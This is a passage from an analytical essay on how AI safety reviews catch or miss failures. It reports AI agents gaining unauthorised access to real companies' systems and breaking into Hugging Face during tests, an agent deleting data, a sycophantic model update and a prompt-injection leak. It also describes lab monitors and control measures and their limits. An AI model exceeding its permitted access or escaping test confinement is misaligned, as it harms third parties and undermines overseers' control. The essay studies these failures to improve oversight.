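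In four other incidents, Claude gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during tests built by an outside partner. The tests told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found three of the incidents by searching 141,000 records. In August, it found the fourth, which dated from January, in a batch of records the search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, had Claude read the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

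Anthropic deserves credit for the long search, but seven months is a long time for a break-in to go unnoticed. A count of such incidents before the summer of 2026 therefore mostly measured whether anybody had looked for them.

A retailer can make the same mistake on a smaller scale. If its testers send 150 hostile emails to a test copy of the support agent that is still connected to the real payment processor, every successful attack pays out real money. The team should diagram the test setup as well as the product, and check where each one connects to outside systems.

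### What the laboratories changed

OpenAI now requires monitors that read the model's reasoning in every training run and evaluation where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It has put stronger barriers between risky tests and the internet, and is writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. These changes came alongside its new staged safety reviews.

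The most useful change may be that OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27 the alarm had worked and people had looked at it, so a better alarm would not have helped. If that alert had counted as severe enough for the new rule, the staff on call would have needed to show that it was false in order to continue.

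OpenAI also says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI improved the monitors' ability to detect these kinds of behaviour after studying the incident, so their performance against unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour is still unknown.

Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for a model trying to escape a test or unexpectedly getting onto the internet. The classifier blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. The UK institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its hacking tests.

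Cutting off internet access is the most reliable of these measures, but also the hardest to maintain. Companies want agents that can research and shop on the web, and if a lab never tests them there, its customers will discover the problems instead. Anthropic describes its suspension as temporary, so how well its classifier works will matter more once the tests go back online.

### Launches that a review held back

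Reviews do sometimes delay models. Zico Kolter, who chairs the board committee that oversees safety at OpenAI, testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He added that its requests for more data had delayed models many other times, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the testimony, is a critic of OpenAI, which makes the testimony more believable.

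But Kolter did not say which models the committee delayed or why. A delay shows that somebody acted on a concern. To tell whether the review caught a failure, an outsider would also need to know what was wrong with the model and whether OpenAI fixed it during the delay.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a second case in more detail. A limited number of staff first tried a model built to work on one task for a long time, and they saw new kinds of failure that the evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, trained the model further, and added monitoring of whole tasks and more controls for users. It then restored limited access.

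The review's formal evaluations missed the problems, but its small trial, with people watching, caught them before any customer had the model. The record covers every step from the finding to the redesign, which is rare, but it comes from OpenAI alone. OpenAI published it on July 20, 2026, the same day it worked out that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

Astra is a third candidate. OpenAI delayed its release in August while it reconsidered its safety practices, partly because of a preliminary version of the Critical rating, so an assessment under a written framework did slow a launch. But the Hugging Face breach had happened a month earlier, and nobody can tell how long the delay would have been without it. Not For Private Gain also objects that OpenAI had promised to define the safeguards for such a model before one arrived, then improvised them. That criticism seems right, although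 delaying the launch and improvising safeguards was still better than launching on schedule.

A restricted launch is weaker evidence than any of these. For example, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to certain customers, possibly because of a safety review. But a company can also restrict a release because it is short of computing power or wants to charge more, so the restriction proves little without a record of the decision.

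### The five cases against the five conditions

| Case | Listed | Found | Prioritised | Acted on | Still valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Yes, broadly | Partly, as testers' unease | No | No | Doubtful, since personal use had grown |
| EchoLeak | Yes | Yes as a general threat; this route not known | Yes, as a general threat | Yes, but the control failed | Not known |
| Replit's agent | Yes | Not known | Not known | No effective control | Not known |
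| Hugging Face breach | Yes | Yes, by some staff | No | Only in part | No, the test lacked the product's safeguards |
| Claude's false police tip | Yes, broadly | No | Not reached | Not reached | Doubtful, since the test was a new use |

All five failures in the table became famous, and a famous AI failure is likely to be of a kind that already has a name. The "yes" in every row of the first column therefore does not support the conclusion that catalogues are complete and companies merely fail to use them.

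The table also cannot show how well reviews work, because it includes only cases where something went wrong. Suppose one company's reviews stop 90 of every 100 failures and another's stop 10. Both companies would still have enough failures to fill five rows, and every row would contain at least one unmet condition. To compare the two, a researcher would also need data on the failures that the reviews prevented.

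Hindsight affects the middle columns most. Everyone now knows which alert on June 27 mattered, but the staff on call had to judge it among all the others, and the number of false alarms they saw that month is not known. GPT-4o's testers likewise look perceptive today, but if testers find half of all updates slightly off and most of those turn out fine, OpenAI's decision was more reasonable than it looks. In its technical report, as quoted by Axios, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, but in its blog post of the same day it wrote "should have".

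Researchers could reduce this bias by collecting design documents from before each failure and mixing them with documents from similar systems that ran without trouble. Reviewers who did not know the outcomes would then list and rank the threats they saw. If they ranked the threats that caused the real failures no higher for the systems that failed than for the others, the warning signs were only visible afterwards. Most companies would be reluctant to hand over such documents, but a regulator investigating an incident may be able to demand them.

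A "yes" in the first column also depends on how broad the entries are. With hindsight, anyone could write "excessive agency" beside EchoLeak, Replit, Hugging Face and the police tip, since each system could do more than it needed to. A stricter standard requires a specific sentence that would have led a reviewer to the cause. Replit easily meets it because OWASP gives an example about deleting documents, and EchoLeak meets it too. The Hugging Face breach is arguable, because "rogue agents" describes what happened but a reviewer would have had to think of applying it to a test. The GPT-4o update and the police tip probably fail, because a general warning about emotional entanglement would not lead a reviewer to a reward for thumbs up, nor would an entry about permissions lead one to a form on a page about a murder.
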